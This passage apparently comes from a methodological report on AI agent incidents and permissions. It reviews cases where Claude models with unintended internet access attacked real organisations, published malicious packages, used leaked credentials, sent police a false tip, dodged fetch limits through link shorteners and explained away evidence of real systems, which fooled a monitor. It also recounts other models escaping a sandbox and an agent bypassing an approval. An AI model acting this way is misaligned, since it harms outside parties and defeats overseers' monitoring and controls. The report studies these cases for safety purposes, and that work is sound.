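Four incidents at Anthropic bear more directly on the question of permissions, because each began with network access that the agent was not supposed to have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes Claude models attempting exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the internet accessible.

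Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed the internet was simulated. It changed its assessment in September. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but it had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

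The open connection, the false statement in the prompt, the missing limits on targets, the disabled safeguards and the model's own tendencies all contributed. To weigh some of them, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs shortly before a harmful step, changed one thing, and counted what the model did next. It also tested its current safeguards on the recordings and built a simulated version of the exercise:

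| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No stated limit on targets | Mythos 5 run, with and without a reminder of the limits | Stopped in 90% of replays with a reminder just before the step, 40% with one three turns earlier, 0% with none |
| No sign that access was forbidden | Opus 4.7 run, with and without a notice on the real site | Acted on the site in 69% of replays without the notice and 23% with it |
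| No way to give up | Research model's run, with a command to end the task | Gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target |
| Safeguards switched off | Auto mode's classifier, applied to the recorded actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions by Mythos 5, 55% by Opus 4.7 and 7% by the research model |
| The model itself | Simulated exercise, 150 runs per model | Severe harm in 82% of runs with Mythos 5 and 33% with its successor, Mythos 5.1 |

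Evidence that the target was real made little difference by comparison. Adding a record of the company's years in business left Opus 4.7's rate almost unchanged, at 67%.

The percentages can't be added up to divide the blame. If an incident needed both an open connection and a missing limit, fixing either would have prevented it, so each is fully responsible in that sense. The replays also begin from only a few moments in three incidents. A hundred replays of one moment give a precise estimate for that moment but little evidence about other runs, and the model may continue misbehaving partly because the record already shows it doing so.

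Internet access was a fixed condition in every replay. No experiment is needed to show that access was necessary, because a model without a connection can't attack an outside company. But the replays don't show how the connection combined with the other causes. Anthropic could study that on a simulated internet with a factorial design that varies whether the prompt discloses the connection, whether it states the limits, and whether the model can reach the target. With 150 runs for each of the eight combinations, the experiment would have 80% power to detect an average effect of about 8 percentage points and an interaction of about 16. The main weakness would be that the internet really is simulated, so a model that concluded this would no longer be mistaken.

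### How many runs lie behind each count

The published reports do give some numbers of runs, but they lead to wildly different rates:

| Source of the count | Runs with an incident | Runs or transcripts examined | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's September review | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

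The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did at the time, and in nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such runs in that exercise was probably between 10% and 36%.

Anthropic's two reviews were searches for incidents, and a good search covers as many transcripts as possible, so the number searched is a poor denominator for an incident rate. The 481 million transcripts include training exercises and logs from helper agents, most of which had no chance of producing such an incident. The 141,006 runs are a better match because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but that group is much broader than the runs in which it did. Calculating a useful rate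 would require the number of runs in which the faulty connection was actually open. If there were 700 such runs, about one in 100 led to an incident, but if there were 70,000, the rate was about one in 10,000.

Dividing the institute's rate by Anthropic's would not measure the effect of granting internet access, because the exercises, models and prompts also differed. The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's total attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they could be counted as one incident or four.

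All these counts are only as complete as the search. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because it had accepted the model's claims about a simulation. If two models differ in how well they explain away their actions, such a monitor could make the more harmful one look safer.

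### Withdrawing live internet access

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. Its summary lists four kinds of behaviour, such as getting around a fee or an access restriction to reach data, but does not give a number of runs. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not cover submitting forms.

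Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the running example, this is equivalent to withdrawing permission B. The precaution was sensible, but Anthropic will learn little from it about how the models behave. Evaluations without a live connection can't affect real websites, so these incidents should stop even if the models would still cause them with access.

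As evidence about B, the withdrawal has most of the faults that a planned withdrawal design avoids. Anthropic withdrew access after a bad period, and from every evaluation at once. It had also changed its protections and models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced several new protections on August 31, including monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and newer models had replaced Mythos 5 in the meantime.

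The suspension covers only evaluations, so Anthropic's internal use of Claude can serve as a rough comparison. If unintended actions also became rarer in internal use over the same months, better monitoring or newer models might partly explain the decline. But employees give Claude different tasks from those in an evaluation, so the two might have followed different trends even without the suspension.

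The return of access is a better opportunity. If Anthropic restores it everywhere on the day the new monitoring is ready, it will again change two things at once. It could instead install the monitoring for all evaluations first, then randomly assign each one to no live access, read-only access, or full access. Read-only access might be enough for many evaluations, and it would have prevented the false tip. The restriction would have to be hard to bypass, because in other October cases Claude used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool.

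Anthropic would also have to search for incidents equally thoroughly in every group and wait long enough for them to surface. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the July submission. An incident count made in August would have left out that submission.

### What to log before an incident

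*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors include how developers trained the model, contextual factors include the instructions and material the agent receives, and cognitive factors include mistakes such as misunderstanding a request. To tell which factors mattered, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public reports usually leave out the most useful information, such as the agent's reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

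For an agent whose permissions change over time, a company should keep at least these records:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Permissions in force, and what the agent could actually reach | The intended settings in Anthropic's exercises would have shown no internet access |
| Versions of the model, its instructions, the surrounding software and any automated reviewer | Mythos 5 and its successor behaved very differently in the same simulated exercise |
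| Every tool call, with its input, result and time | Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and published its package at around action 1,400 |
| Every approval and refusal, and whether a person, a rule or a classifier made it | The Kiro agent bypassed an approval step that should have stopped it |
| The task, the assigned arm and the outcome of every run, including clean ones | Without these, the company has incidents but no rate |

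An agent can also gain access it was not meant to have. Anthropic recounts that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July by exploiting an unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had granted them internet access. In a trial of B, such a run would still count in the arm without the permission, but the log should record that the agent got a connection anyway, or the investigators will look for the wrong fault.

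Companies tend to keep detailed logs of runs that went wrong and delete the rest. If storage or privacy is a concern, a company can keep full logs of incidents and of a random sample of clean runs, plus a one-line record of every run's permissions, versions, task type and outcome. The one-line records are enough to calculate rates, and the sample shows whether a step that looks suspicious in an incident is also common in clean runs.

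### Tracing one incident and estimating a rate

With good logs, an investigator can often establish how an incident happened by studying that case alone. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could make deletions reversible without knowing how often agents delete databases. When harm is very rare, tracing individual incidents may be the only method available.

The company can't determine from traces how many incidents it would prevent by withdrawing permission B, which gives agents network access. Suppose teams with B have 50 incidents per 10,000 runs, 45 of them involving a logged network connection, and teams randomly assigned to work without B have 30. Withdrawing B would then prevent 20 incidents per 10,000 runs, not 45. Some incidents may happen only without B, as when an agent that can't download a package damages local files while trying to build a substitute. B can also cause incidents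 that involve no connection, for example if developers who receive it start giving the agent larger tasks.

A single run can also be a poor guide to what the agent usually does. In July, Anthropic accurately reported that its research model had stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real company, and took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run was unusual.

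A rate comparison, by contrast, can show that B causes more incidents but not how. If B raises incidents from 30 to 50 per 10,000 runs in a randomised trial, the company can withdraw it on that evidence alone. On average, two in five of the incidents with B would not have happened without it, but the rates can't show which ones. They also can't show whether a narrower fix would work, such as blocking uploads or limiting the agent to approved destinations. The company would have to read the logs to find a candidate fix, replay the incidents with it in place, and then test it on a random share of new runs.
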